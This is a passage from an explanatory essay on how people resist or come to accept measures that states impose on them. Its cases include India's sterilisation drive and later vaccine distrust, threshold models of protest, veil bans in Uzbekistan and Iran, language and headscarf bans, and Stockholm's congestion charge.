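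Mrs Gandhi unexpectedly called an election in January 1977 and lost it in March. *The Legacy of Authoritarianism in a Democracy* (Sur, 2022), which studies elections from 1962 to 2023, estimates that the Emergency reduced her Congress party's vote share in later national elections by about four points. Turnout did not fall, but more candidates stood against Congress. Many other things changed in Indian politics over those decades, so comparing states by how many people officials had sterilised is a better test. Congress lost more in states with more sterilisations, most clearly in 1977. The effect was not steady, and Congress did relatively well in those states in 1984, just after Mrs Gandhi's assassination. Voters there had also lived through arrests and censorship, so the losses do not measure anger at sterilisation alone.

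The damage to health care began soon afterwards. In 1978 the ministry that had run the sterilisation drive launched India's first national immunisation programme, and the health workers who had pressed people to be sterilised now urged them to vaccinate their children. Pelras and Renk used a 1982 survey to compare children born after the drive with their older siblings, and asked whether the gap was wider in states that had gone further beyond their official sterilisation targets. Comparing siblings removes any lasting difference between families or states, such as poverty. In a state that had sterilised twice its target, the younger children were 17% less likely to have had any vaccine than they would otherwise have been, a drop of about 14 percentage points from 84%. They were also about a third less likely to have had the triple vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, but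 that estimate is less certain.

The survey covered only 16 states. The published version, *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (2023), uses figures for smaller districts and reaches the same conclusion. Pelras and Renk also tested whether cuts to health services in the worst-affected states explained the pattern, and found that loss of trust explained it better. People living near rural hospitals, who were easier to round up and more likely to see the side effects, reacted more strongly.

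Sur (2022), in *Understanding Vaccine Hesitancy*, looked for the same effect forty years later, in a national survey from 2015–16. An average increase in sterilisations during the Emergency was associated with an 8.1-point fall in the completion of all recommended childhood vaccines, from an average of 32.1%. Sur used the distance from Delhi to each state's capital as an instrument for sterilisations, because Sanjay Gandhi had most influence near Delhi. Distance did not predict sterilisations before 1976, and during the drive it did not predict operations on women, whom officials were not targeting. Mothers in heavily affected states were also more likely to give birth at home, and more likely to say this was because a hospital was unnecessary or untrustworthy than because it was closed or too expensive.

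Sur's long-run estimate is less secure than the comparison of siblings. States near Delhi differ from those in the south in language, schooling and the position of women, all of which could affect vaccination today, and his checks do not rule this out. In a later version of the paper, he also compares places close to either side of a geographical boundary and again finds less vaccination where officials sterilised more people. He estimates that child mortality is 60% higher in heavily affected places, which is a lot to attribute to a campaign that lasted less than a year.

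### Force, harm and deceit

The French campaigns had at least four features that could have destroyed trust: the teams used force, their drugs injured people, some of the drugs did not work, and the rulers were foreign. In India, distrust lasted even though the government was Indian and vasectomy does prevent pregnancy, so neither foreign rule nor ineffective treatment is necessary for lasting distrust.

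Authorities can also lose trust without using force. Pelras and Renk describe two cases in which health workers deceived people instead of compelling them. In the Tuskegee study, American government researchers watched Black men with syphilis for decades without treating them. Alsan and Wanamaker found that after this was revealed in 1972, Black men trusted medicine less and used it less. In Pakistan, the CIA ran a vaccination campaign as cover for its search for Osama bin Laden. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann showed that vaccination rates dropped after this became public and the Taliban used it in propaganda, even though nobody had been forced to attend a clinic and the vaccine itself was not what had hurt people. Officials in India also spread false information to get people to agree to sterilisation.

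The damage that force does by itself is much harder to estimate. The cleanest test would compare a district that imposed a safe, effective and honestly explained treatment with a similar district that offered it. None of these studies made that comparison. British and French Cameroon differed in their whole campaigns, including the drugs they used. Smallpox vaccination in Sweden and COVID-19 certificates in Europe come closest to compulsion without serious harm, but Sweden hardly enforced its law, and nobody has yet tracked the certificates' effect on trust for long enough.

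Which institutions people stopped trusting is some indirect evidence of what caused the distrust. Soldiers and policemen did much of the forcing in Central Africa, yet people in heavily visited areas trust the police and the army as much as anyone else does, while being wary of needles. This is more consistent with families having learned from experience that injections blind people than with general resentment of coercion. In India, where everyone knew which politicians had ordered the sterilisation drive, Sur finds slightly less confidence in politicians today, and fewer vaccinations, in the states with the most sterilisations. People seem to keep distrusting whatever they think hurt them. If so, a mandate for a safe vaccine should do much less lasting damage to trust than atoxyl did, although Leicester shows that it can still provoke years of resistance.

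Justified distrust can persist after the reasons for it have gone. In 1990 health workers in Cameroon met resistance to a tetanus vaccine, which anthropologists traced partly to memories of the sleeping sickness campaigns. Tetanus does not spread from person to person, so the workers were not asking anyone to be vaccinated to protect their neighbours. Most of those who refused would probably have wanted the vaccine if they had known the facts and believed them. But workers in the earlier campaigns had also told their parents and grandparents that an injection was for their own good, and villagers had no easy way to tell that the claim was now true.

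## How refusal becomes organised resistance to modernising states

A mother in Cameroon who distrusts nurses can refuse a vaccine on her own by staying at home. Defying a government in public is more dangerous, and the danger depends on how many other people do it. Most people can therefore dislike a government for years without protesting, and then bring it down within months.

Rules about dress, language and worship are especially likely to provoke organised resistance. A dress rule applies to everyone from the same day, and neighbours can see who has obeyed it. People then treat a hat or a veil as a sign of which side the wearer is on, whatever the wearer intends. Congregations and guilds already have leaders and places to meet, so objectors don't have to build an organisation. In the Uluguru disturbances of 1955, the factions in a dynastic feud may have given objectors a similar existing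 organisation.

### One person's threshold

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes each person by a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts even if nobody else has, while someone with a threshold of 5 waits until five others have acted, perhaps because the police can arrest one person more easily than six.

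Suppose ten householders in each of two villages dislike a new rule, and their thresholds for openly refusing to obey it are:

| Village | Thresholds | Number who end up refusing |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |
| Second | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |

In the first village, one person refuses but nobody else joins, because everyone else needs to see at least two refusals first. In the second village, a person with a threshold of 1 joins the first refuser. Those two bring in a third, and so on until all ten have refused. The villages differ by one point in one person's threshold, which a survey of attitudes would almost certainly miss.

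The general rule is r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], where r(t) is the share of people who have joined by time t and F[r(t)] is the share whose thresholds are at or below r(t). The protest stops growing when r(t + 1) equals r(t). Granovetter concludes that we should not infer people's attitudes from the size of a protest. Newspapers would report one troublemaker in the first village and a radical crowd in the second, though the people are nearly identical.

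Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, explains where such thresholds might come from. He separates a person's private preference, which she would express in a secret ballot, from the one she shows in public. Hiding her opinion costs her some integrity, but showing it can cost her the approval of whichever side is stronger. Let x be her private opposition to the government, from 0 to 1, and S the share of people she expects to oppose it openly. With invented numbers, suppose that approval is worth 10 times the share of people on the side she publicly takes, and that integrity is worth 4 times how closely her public position matches her private one. She joins the opposition when:

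10S + 4x > 10(1 − S) + 4(1 − x), so S > 0.7 − 0.4x

A person who privately hates the government (x = 1) joins the open opposition once she expects it to include 30% of people. Someone in the middle joins at 50%, and even a sincere supporter gives in at 70%. If everyone expects open opposition to stay below 30%, nobody joins, and a government that everyone hates looks secure. *Now out of Never*, Kuran's later article on the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, argues that people there misled even themselves in this way about the chances of an uprising.

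Compliance is poor evidence of consent, partly because people who hide their views also mislead one another. A secret ballot can easily expose the pretence, as India's 1977 election did. Without one, the pretence may last a long time. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019) tested Kuran's theory with computer simulations to explain why cascades of open dissent are possible but rare.

### Unveiling in Uzbekistan

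On 8 March 1927, International Women's Day, the Communist Party began a campaign in Soviet Central Asia called the *hujum*, or assault. In Uzbek towns, many women wore a *paranji*, a long robe that hung from the head, and a horsehair screen over the face. At public meetings, women threw these onto bonfires. The party wanted to free women from seclusion, bring them into schools and paid work, and gain them as allies. Gregory Massell argued in *The Surrogate Proletariat* (1974) that because Central Asia had few industrial workers, the party hoped women would take their place as the oppressed group that would support its revolution.

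The party relied on pressure more than law. It told local members to bring their own wives to meetings and have them unveil first. Tens of thousands of women unveiled that spring, but many, including wives of party members, covered themselves again within days or weeks.

Some men responded by insulting, beating, raping and killing unveiled women. The historian Marianne Kamp estimates that about 2,000 women had been killed by 1929, though the records are incomplete. The killers were often the women's neighbours or relatives, and some Muslim clergy encouraged them.

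Thresholds help to explain why the violence worked. Unveiling was also safer when other women did it too, so the party needed a few brave women to go first. By attacking them, the killers raised the other women's thresholds. In the second village of the example, frightening the person with a threshold of 1 into waiting for two others is enough to stop everyone after the first person.

The party only partly retreated. It made such killings a crime against the state, punishable by death, and repeatedly discussed banning the veil across the republic but never did. After 1929 it put more effort into schools, jobs and collective farms. Many women still wore the paranji in the 1930s and 1940s, but by the 1960s it was rare in the cities. By then a generation of girls had grown up with Soviet schooling, and the state had become much better at controlling daily life, so the change does not show that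 the 1927 campaign eventually persuaded people.

Historians disagree about what the opponents were resisting. Douglas Northrop argues in *Veiled Empire* (2004) that the Soviet attack turned the veil into a symbol of Uzbek and Muslim identity, so keeping it on became a way to defy a foreign power. Kamp's *The New Woman in Uzbekistan* (2006) puts more weight on a conflict among Uzbeks. Some local reformers had argued for unveiling before 1927, and some women had already unveiled. On her account, the killings were a way for men to keep control of women. Both accounts can be true, but Kamp's matters more for judging what the women wanted. A woman who stayed veiled in 1928 may have wanted the veil or feared being murdered, so the party's opponents could not assume she had refused freely. Nor could the party treat a woman's unveiling as free consent if her husband's job depended on it.

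### Iran from the veil ban to the revolution

Reza Shah, who ruled Iran from 1925, wanted a strong, centralised country that looked European. In July 1935, people gathered at a shrine in Mashhad to protest against a rule that men wear brimmed hats, and troops killed many of them. In January 1936 he banned the veil. Officials had to bring their wives to receptions unveiled. Police pulled veils off women in the street, and some women hardly left home for years.

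Most people obeyed the veil ban in public, but it did not outlast Reza Shah's rule. Britain and the Soviet Union invaded Iran in 1941 and forced him to abdicate in favour of his son, Mohammad Reza. The police stopped enforcing the ban, and many women put their veils back on. The number of unveiled women in 1940 would therefore have been a badly misleading measure of the ban's success.

In 1963 the new shah launched the White Revolution, which redistributed landlords' estates, sent young conscripts to teach in villages and gave women the vote. According to the government, over 99% of voters approved it in a referendum. In Kuran's terms, this result measures public preferences, because few people thought they could safely vote no. Ruhollah Khomeini, a senior cleric, attacked the shah's rule and his dependence on the United States. When police arrested him that June, crowds rioted in several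 cities and troops shot many people. The government exiled him the next year.

The monarchy then survived for fifteen years. Kuran reports that in September 1977 a CIA study called Iran an island of stability. In January 1978, police killed protesters in the religious city of Qom. Shia Muslims hold a mourning ceremony forty days after a death, so people knew when to gather again. Police killed some of those mourners, which set another date. The protests grew through the year, and in the autumn oil workers went on strike. The shah left in January 1979, and his government fell in February.

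Khomeini was surprised too. In spring 1978 he privately told associates that the shah would probably survive, and in December his aides were still looking for a country that would take Khomeini in when his French visa ran out.

The rival explanations each fit part of this history. Defence of religion against imposed Western ways only partly explains the opposition to the shah, because secular liberals and communists also joined and the veil ban had lapsed decades earlier. Some women who normally went bareheaded wore the chador, a full-length cloak, to demonstrations to show their opposition to the shah, without wanting a new ruler to impose it. When Khomeini called in March 1979 for women in government offices to cover themselves, thousands marched in protest.

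Ervand Abrahamian, in *Iran Between Two Revolutions* (1982), blames uneven development for the 1979 revolution. The shah modernised the economy and created a large educated middle class, but gave it no share in power, and from 1975 he allowed only one party. Other writers point to inflation and then a slump after the oil boom, to the brutality of the secret police, or to the shah's illness and his hesitation between concessions and force. Many states have had slumps and secret police without a revolution, though a combination of causes might still have been decisive in Iran.

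Mosques explain some of the organisation, because clerics could raise money, spread recorded sermons and gather crowds where the government had closed other meeting places. But Charles Kurzman points out in *The Unthinkable Revolution in Iran* (2004) that Khomeini's supporters did not control most mosques when the protests began. He thinks people joined in large numbers once they believed that many others would. This is close to Kuran's explanation, in which people could hate the shah for different reasons, hide it, and then discover one another in the street.

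But Kuran's account is hard to test. Nobody measured Iranians' private opinions in 1977, so we can't tell how many had hidden their dislike of the shah and how many came to dislike him during 1978, perhaps because his troops were shooting people.

### Parents who work harder

People who cannot protest safely can still teach their children what the state is trying to remove. Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, model this as a choice parents make. A child either takes a trait, such as a religion, directly from her parents or copies a randomly chosen adult. The parents love her but, like a paternalistic state, judge her life by their own preferences. Bisin and Verdier call this imperfect empathy.

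In the form set out by Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, the chance that a child takes her parents' trait is:

P = τ + (1 − τ)q

Here τ is the parents' effort, measured as their chance of passing the trait on directly, and q is the share of adults who have it. Effort is costly, and with a simple form of cost the parents choose:

τ = (1 − q)V

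V is how much parents mind their child taking the other trait. Parents whose trait is common make less effort to pass it on, because their children will often pick it up from other people. As the trait becomes rarer, they make more effort, which is why a minority can survive for generations in the model. If each group's effort were fixed, the group whose parents tried harder would eventually absorb the other, even if it started out smaller.

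Harder work by parents does not guarantee backlash, because it may only partly replace what the child has lost. Suppose a language ban removes half the adults from whom a child might pick up her parents' culture, so that q falls from 20% to 10%. With invented values of V for two families, the equations give:

| Family | Effort before | Chance of passing on the trait before | Effort after | Chance after |
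|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed (V = 0.8) | 0.64 | 71% | 0.72 | 75% |
| Less committed (V = 0.4) | 0.32 | 46% | 0.36 | 42% |

Both families try harder, but only the committed one more than makes up for the loss. The same ban can therefore strengthen a culture in some homes and weaken it in others, so a government that looks only at the average may see almost no change.

### German in American schools

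Between 1917 and 1923, twenty-three American states banned elementary schools from teaching in foreign languages or from teaching foreign languages as subjects. Germans were the largest foreign-born group, and the war had turned opinion against them. Ohio and Indiana singled out German in their 1919 laws. *Backlash* (Fouka 2020) studied what happened to the children affected by these laws.

In the 2016 version of the paper, Fouka compared men with German-born parents in Ohio and Indiana with similar men across the border in Michigan and Kentucky, which had no such law. In each state she also compared those who were of school age when the laws were in force with those already too old. If the younger men differ from the older ones more in the states with bans, the ban is a likely cause, as long as nothing else changed there for that age group. She traced 14,593 of the 30,987 men and boys in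 her 1920 census sample to later censuses, which showed whom they had married and what they had named their children. Army records showed who had volunteered in the Second World War.

The ban seems to have made men with two German parents less assimilated. They gave their children more German names, a change about as large as from Ted to Adelbert. They were 7 percentage points less likely to volunteer, in a group where only about 13% of the younger men did. They were also 7 to 9 points more likely to marry within their ethnic group, but this result is weaker. It appears only after adjusting for the number of possible German partners, and Warren's *English-Only Education and Immigrant Integration* gives only about 1 point in its summary of the same study.

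Children of mixed couples reacted less, or in the opposite direction. The ban widened the gap between them and children with two German parents, as expected from the example of the two families. The reaction was also stronger where Germans were a smaller share of the population and where there were more Lutherans, whose church ran German-language schools. Fouka and Reich (2024) report in *Nation Building and AI* that attendance at Lutheran Sunday schools increased after the bans. This is the most direct evidence that parents replaced what the schools had stopped teaching.

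But during the First World War itself, German immigrants responded to hostility by giving themselves and their children more American names and applying for citizenship in greater numbers, Fouka found in *How Do Immigrants Respond to Discrimination?*. Adults facing mobs and employers may have conformed outwardly, while boys who went through the restricted schools expressed a stronger German identity years later, when it was safer. Warren also summarises research by Adriana Lleras-Muney and Allison Shertzer, which found that English-only laws made little difference on average to the fluency, schooling or army service of immigrants from all non-English-speaking countries. The strong reaction may have been limited to a group with its own schools and churches and a particular reason to feel targeted.

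The laws did achieve one narrower aim. Most church schools never went back to teaching in German, even after the Supreme Court struck down the laws covering private schools in 1923.

### Headscarves in French schools

In 1994 the French education ministry told head teachers to ban Islamic veils, and in 2004 parliament banned conspicuous religious symbols in state schools. In *Political Secularism and Muslim Integration in the West*, Abdelgadir and Fouka (2019) studied the 2004 ban by comparing Muslim women with other women, and those young enough to be at school under the ban with those who had already left. The gap in secondary school attainment more than doubled, according to the Economic Research Forum's *France's headscarf ban* (2019), and fewer of the affected women later took part in the labour force. Abdelgadir and Fouka also found that the ban strengthened both religious and national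 identity, which does not fit a simple story of rejection.

*Behind the Veil* (Maurin and Navarrete, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion about 1994, finding that the ban coincided with a significant improvement in Muslim girls' attainment. *Effects of Banning the Veil in French Schools* (Maurin and Navarrete Hernandez) offers an explanation. Girls had trouble at school if they wore a veil and at home if they took it off. Once the school forbade veils, parents could no longer blame their daughters for going bareheaded. If this is right, the ban gave some girls more freedom even though it reduced their formal choices.

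The latest study, Montpetit's *Behind the Veil of Origin*, contradicts that result too. It finds that the 1994 instruction lowered the share of Muslim women who finished high school by over 18% of its previous level, and that the effect faded only after six year groups. It attributes the drop mainly to mistrust of schools and a stronger sense of discrimination, and finds little sign that parents changed how they invested in their daughters' education. So even where the ban did harm, the mechanism probably differed from the one in Ohio.

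Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers identified Muslims. Montpetit shows that both earlier studies misclassified some women's religion. Random errors would mainly make a real effect look smaller. Misclassification could reverse the estimated effect only if the misclassified women followed a different trend, for example because families from the same country but of another faith were doing better at school for other reasons. Researchers with records on thousands of women disagreed about whether one classroom rule had helped or hurt, though most of the evidence now points to harm.

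### Turkey's lasting reforms

Turkey's government imposed its dress rule alongside several other reforms. In March 1924 it abolished the caliphate, the highest office in Sunni Islam, and put all schools under a secular ministry. In 1925 it made men wear brimmed hats and closed the dervish lodges, where Sufi orders met. In 1926 it replaced religious family law with a version of the Swiss civil code, and in 1928 it replaced Arabic script with Latin letters. The constitution has described the state as secular since an amendment in February 1937 (*Secularism in Turkey*).

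A Kurdish sheikh led a large revolt in 1925, for both national and religious reasons, and crowds in several towns protested against the hats. The government crushed the revolt and hanged some of the protesters. Yet the Latin alphabet and secular family law have lasted for a century, through changes of government that could have ended them.

Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, who led the reforms, had advantages that Reza Shah lacked. He had won a war of independence, so opponents found it harder to present him as a tool of foreigners. He also built on earlier changes. The Century Foundation's *Turkey's Troubled Experiment with Secularism* traces the secularisation of law to the Ottoman Empire, which issued a major reform edict in 1839. Atatürk's government employed the imams and closed the religious orders that might have organised opposition. It discouraged the veil but did not ban it nationally, so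 most women never had to choose between their religious duty and the law.

Turkish voters could also undo individual measures later. The state had required the call to prayer in Turkish from 1932, but in 1950 a newly elected government allowed it in Arabic again while keeping the alphabet and the civil code. Iranians under the shah had no similar way to reject one reform and keep the others.

The reforms did not make everybody secular. Fouka and Reich report research by Seyhun Orçan Sakalli, who found that children of religious parents reacted to a reform that secularised schooling much like the children of two German parents in Ohio, and became more attached to religion. *Religious Rebound, Political Backlash, and the Youngest Cohort* examined several decades of Turkish surveys and found little evidence that each generation was less religious than the one before. Universities banned headscarves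 from 1997, and an elected government with Islamist roots ended the ban in 2010.

Secular schooling could still make people less religious. *Does Secular Education Impact Religiosity, Electoral Participation and the Propensity to Vote* (2014) studied a reform that kept pupils in secular schools for longer. Women who got more schooling because of it were less likely to call themselves religious or cover their heads. This fits Sakalli's result if the extra years mattered most for girls whose families were not strongly committed either way. Unlike a hat law, the schooling also gave women something useful.

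### Quiet compliance and revolt

*Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash* (Fouka, 2023) reviews cases in which states tried to create a common identity through schools. Some succeeded, some had no effect and some backfired. Backlash seems more likely when the new identity is far from what families value, when penalties for resisting are light, and when people gain little by complying. In nineteenth-century France, by contrast, villagers who learned French could get jobs in the state administration.

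The advice to enforce strictly calls for caution, because enforcement can appear to work while it lasts and fail once it ends. Police forced Iranian women to unveil in 1936, but the women put their veils back on when the police stopped. In Kuran's model, penalties keep opposition hidden and may leave it intact. Penalties are more likely to produce lasting change if they stay in place until a generation has grown up under the new rule and benefited from it, as happened with Turkey's alphabet.

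To move from quiet compliance to revolt, opponents also seem to need a place to meet that the government does not control and a reason to think that others will join them, such as a funeral that will draw a crowd or a ruler who has begun to hesitate. Where people can vote out a government or repeal a single rule, they have less reason to take the much greater risk of revolt.

These conditions are plausible causes of revolution, but the evidence for this is weak. Fouka could compare thousands of men on either side of a state border, but there is no otherwise identical Iran whose shah did not interfere with women's dress. Turkey is a poor substitute because it had a different clergy, no oil income and, from 1950, competitive elections. Writers also choose their cases knowing how they ended. As Kuran points out, people reveal so many old grievances after a revolution that writers can find support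 for almost any theory.

More data would not entirely solve the problem of predicting revolutions. *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs* (Bueno de Mesquita 2010) models a small revolutionary group that uses violence to persuade the public that many people oppose the government. In the model, the same country, with the same grievances and the same police, can either face a possible revolution or be certain to stay calm, depending on what people expect of one another. A historian who knew every Iranian's private opinion in 1977 might still have been unable to predict whether the shah would fall.

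## When people come to accept what was imposed

Opposition to an imposed measure sometimes fades. In 2005, just before Stockholm began charging drivers to enter and leave its inner city, about two-thirds of residents with an opinion opposed the charge. By 2011, about two-thirds supported it. This is probably the best evidence for officials who want to impose a measure first and seek approval later. The transport researcher Jonas Eliasson has examined in detail why opinion changed.

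### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stockholm's congestion charge began with a broken promise. Before the 2002 election, the city's Social Democratic mayor said publicly that there would be no road tolls in the next term. Her party then needed the Greens' support to govern the country, and the Greens demanded a full-scale trial of congestion charges in the capital. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) describes a heated debate in which opponents, confident of winning, called for a referendum. The referendum was held, but only after the trial.

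The trial ran from 3 January to 31 July 2006. On weekdays, drivers paid €1 to €2, depending on the hour, each time they crossed a line around the inner city. Traffic across the line fell by about 22%, and congestion fell by 30% to 50%. In the September referendum, 53% of the city's valid votes were for keeping the charge. The Social Democrats lost power on the same day, and ACCESS Magazine's *Political and Public Acceptability of Congestion Pricing* notes that the victory for the tolls brought no extra votes to the parties behind them. But every party had promised to respect the referendum, so the new centre-right majority brought the charge back in August 2007.

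Eliasson compared six surveys that asked people how they would vote on the charge. Five of them offered the same choice of answers:

| Survey | Yes | No | Don't know | Yes, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 38% | 50% | 11% | 43% |
| 2005 | 30% | 59% | 10% | 34% |
| Spring 2006, during the trial | 48% | 43% | 8% | 53% |
| December 2007 | 52% | 28% | 19% | 65% |
| 2011 | 57% | 27% | 15% | 68% |

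Support for the congestion charge later passed 70%. Börjesson reports in *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* that support dropped to 60% in 2016, after the peak charge rose by 75% and drivers began paying on a bypass that had been free.

### Other measures that people came to accept

Smokers in Ireland changed their minds even faster. The country banned smoking in pubs and other workplaces in March 2004. Fong and colleagues (2006) surveyed Irish smokers shortly before the ban and again about a year later. Support for a total ban rose from 13% to 46% for pubs and from 45% to 77% for restaurants. The change is impressive because the ban restricted smokers more than anyone else, though most still did not support a total ban in pubs.

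American opinion on seat-belt laws shifted more, but over a much longer period. In a 1984 Gallup poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed compulsory seat belts. By the early 2000s, federal surveys found almost nine in ten in favour. Many of the later respondents had never driven without such a law, so the figures do not show that the original opponents changed their minds. Massachusetts voters repealed their state's law in November 1986, less than a year after it took effect. They kept a second law in 1994, when most other states had similar laws and wearing a belt had become ordinary.

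Acceptance of road charges elsewhere has been mixed. *Scandinavian Toll Cordons' Effects* (Franklin, Eliasson and colleagues, 2016) reports that opposition to toll rings in Oslo, Trondheim and Bergen shrank after drivers began paying. New York began charging drivers $9 to enter lower Manhattan in January 2025. A month earlier, 29% of voters in the state had supported the plan and 51% had opposed it. By March, 33% supported the toll and 40% opposed it, according to Streetsblog Mass' *Globe/Suffolk Poll Confirms That Fewer Drivers Would Clog City's Roadways* (2026). NY1's *Congestion pricing disapproval falls, city voters approve* (2025) reports that city voters favoured keeping the toll by 42% to 35%, but suburban voters wanted it gone by 48% to 30%. The pollsters had changed the question from whether to bring in the toll to whether to keep it, which may account for some of the shift.

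Gothenburg, Sweden, introduced a congestion charge in 2013. Support was 27% just before the charge began and rose afterward, but 55% voted to abolish it in a referendum the next year. The vote was advisory, and politicians kept the charge because it was paying for a large package of transport projects. After they raised it in 2015, support fell and kept falling.

Edinburgh held its referendum before any charge began, and a clear majority voted no, according to Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes 'yes' to congestion charging*. Stockholm would probably have voted no too in late 2005, so whoever sets the date of such a vote has a lot of influence over the result.

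### Four explanations

People may come to approve of a measure because they learn that it works, because they get used to it, because its opponents leave or fall silent, or because the authority shapes their views. Each explanation predicts something different:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| People learned that it worked | Belief in its benefits rises, and support rises mainly among people whose beliefs changed |
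| They got used to it | Support rises in every group, whatever people believe about the benefits |
| Opponents left or fell silent | Individuals keep their views, but fewer opponents live there or say what they think |
| The authority shaped their views | Support follows official messages and rises most among people who received them |

The ideal study would interview the same people before and after the change, including those who move away. It would record their beliefs about the measure, what they had read about it and how much it cost them, and let them answer in secret. It would also need a similar city with the same publicity but no charge. Eliasson surveyed different people each time, so he could follow groups but not individuals.

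Learning about the charge's effects explained little of the rise in support. The share of people who thought the charge had reduced congestion rose somewhat in 2006, then fell back to roughly its 2004 level by 2010, while support stayed high. Support also grew within groups that held the same belief about the charge's effects. Among those who expected or saw "some benefits", support rose from a low of 35% to a peak of 77%, and it more than tripled among those who thought the charge did nothing.

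Eliasson estimated how much changing beliefs could explain by holding support within each belief group at its 2004 level and letting only the sizes of the groups change. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 40 people in 100 think a charge works. If 60% of them support it and 20% of the other 60 do, total support is 24 + 12 = 36. Later, 50 people think it works and total support is 68. If support within each group had stayed the same, the total would have been 30 + 10 = 40. The change in beliefs therefore accounts for 4 of the 32 extra supporters, and something else must explain the other 28.

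Self-interest does not explain the change either. People without cars, people who never crossed the line and people who often paid all became more favourable to the charge. Among frequent payers, support rose from 15% to 53%. Some people had probably feared that the charge would disrupt their lives more than it did, but that can't be the main reason people without cars changed their minds.

Getting used to the charge fits this pattern better. Before it started, drivers may have cared more about the money they would lose than the time they would gain. Once they were paying it, the time they would lose without it may have seemed more important. *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing* (Hess and Börjesson, 2019) compared four cities and concluded that people tend to support whatever arrangement they already have. *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (Börjesson,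 Eliasson and Hamilton, 2016) reached a similar conclusion about Gothenburg, and found that larger-than-expected benefits explained none of the change there. But getting used to the charge cannot explain why support in Gothenburg later kept falling. "Status quo bias" may also be partly a name for whatever the causes researchers measured don't explain.

Some opponents did stop expressing a view. Between spring 2006 and December 2007, support rose by 12 points among people with an opinion, but the share of all respondents who said yes rose by only 4. The share who said no fell by 15 points, while "don't know" rose by 11. Much of the 12-point gain therefore came from opponents becoming indifferent. But from 2005 to 2011 the yes share nearly doubled, from 30% to 57%, so opponents' silence cannot account for most of the change over the whole period. The surveys cannot show how many opponents moved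 away.

Politicians and journalists also changed their tone. During the trial, the share of newspaper articles favourable to the charge rose from 3% to 42%. *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* found that coverage and public opinion turned at about the same time, so it is unclear which influenced the other. After the referendum, the national government and the region agreed to spend the revenue on a new road around the city, and all the parties came to support the charge. Eliasson favours the explanation that people stopped associating the charge with a moral quarrel over cars, taxes and broken promises and began to judge it as a practical way to manage traffic. He admits that this is partly speculation. If he is right, the authorities did shape opinion, but through a public bargain that anyone could criticise.

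People also forgot that they had changed their minds. Between 2005 and 2006, the share of all respondents who would vote yes rose by about 19 points. In a survey in late 2007, only 13% said they had become more positive during 2006. This means people may not remember objecting to a policy, even if the official who imposed it expects them to thank him later.

### What Tanzania's village schools taught

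Many farmers resisted Tanzania's forced villagization, but *State Building in a Diverse Society* (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, 2024) found that people who were children in the new villages grew up more attached to the nation and more accepting of state authority.

They compared both places and age groups. In 1978 the share of a district's rural population living in registered villages ranged from 52% to 100%. People born between 1960 and 1971 were young enough to take a new school subject, political education, while villagization was under way. People born between 1948 and 1959 were too old for it. As Fouka did with the German-language bans, the researchers checked whether the gap between the younger and older groups was wider where the policy had gone further:

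effect = (younger − older, more villagized) − (younger − older, less villagized)

In a made-up example, the younger group scores 0.92 on national identity and the older group 0.86 in a heavily villagized district, a gap of 0.06. In a less villagized district, the scores are 0.88 and 0.86, a gap of 0.02. The estimated effect is the difference between the two gaps, 0.04. This estimate would be misleading if young people in heavily villagized districts were changing faster for some other reason, but the researchers found no such trend among people who had left school before the policy began.

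The outcomes were measured in surveys in 2005 and 2008, with 849 people in the main comparison. Respondents reported whether they felt more Tanzanian or more a member of their ethnic group. Where the share of people in villages was 8 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), the younger group's national identity was stronger by 0.23 standard deviations, or about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The younger group was also more likely to say that citizens should show more respect for authority (by 0.17 standard deviations) and that government should look after people as a parent does (by 0.23). They did not trust other ethnic groups any more than older people did.

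The lessons are the most likely cause of the effect on national identity. The government had taken over all schools in 1969, and its textbooks put nation and state above tribe. The effect appears only among people who finished primary school, and it mostly disappears among those who started school after the policy ended. It was no stronger in ethnically mixed districts, so contact between groups probably didn't cause it. Prosperity didn't cause it either, because the affected group was, if anything, poorer. Selective migration could explain at most about a third of the effect.

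Carlitz and colleagues interpret the answers about authority as a sign that the state had become more legitimate to people. They acknowledge that other researchers use the same question to measure how little people want to hold leaders to account. Respondents may also have been cautious, since 59% believed the government had sent the interviewer. The researchers adjusted for this belief in their results on national identity, but it is a reason to doubt that the respect people professed for authority was entirely sincere.

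Nobody asked these people whether the government had been right to move their families. Most were children at the time, and their parents were the ones who had refused. National identity among older people was no higher in heavily villagized districts. In an earlier thesis, co-author Philip Osafo-Kwaako found that people who had experienced only villagization or only the political lessons were less favourable to one-party rule. The later study therefore shows that a state can raise a generation to accept its authority, but not that the people it compelled came to approve.

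### Consent after the fact

Gerald Dworkin described parental paternalism as a wager that the child will later approve. In *Justifying Paternalism* (1977), the philosopher Rosemary Carter extended this idea to adults, arguing that consent is what justifies paternalism and that it can come afterwards. This seems right in simple cases. If you grab a friend's arm as she steps in front of a bus and she thanks you a second later, few people would say you had wronged her.

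Later approval may not justify an interference, because the interference may itself have produced the approval. A brainwasher could guarantee his victim's thanks, and more thorough brainwashing would then seem better justified. Carter therefore excluded consent that the interference had manufactured, but it is hard to say exactly what that excludes. A girl whose parents make her learn to read may be grateful because reading has changed how she thinks. Her approval is still some evidence that they acted well, because reading also lets her find arguments against them. Tanzania's political education made pupils less inclined to question leaders, so the pupils' approval is much weaker evidence that the leaders had acted well.

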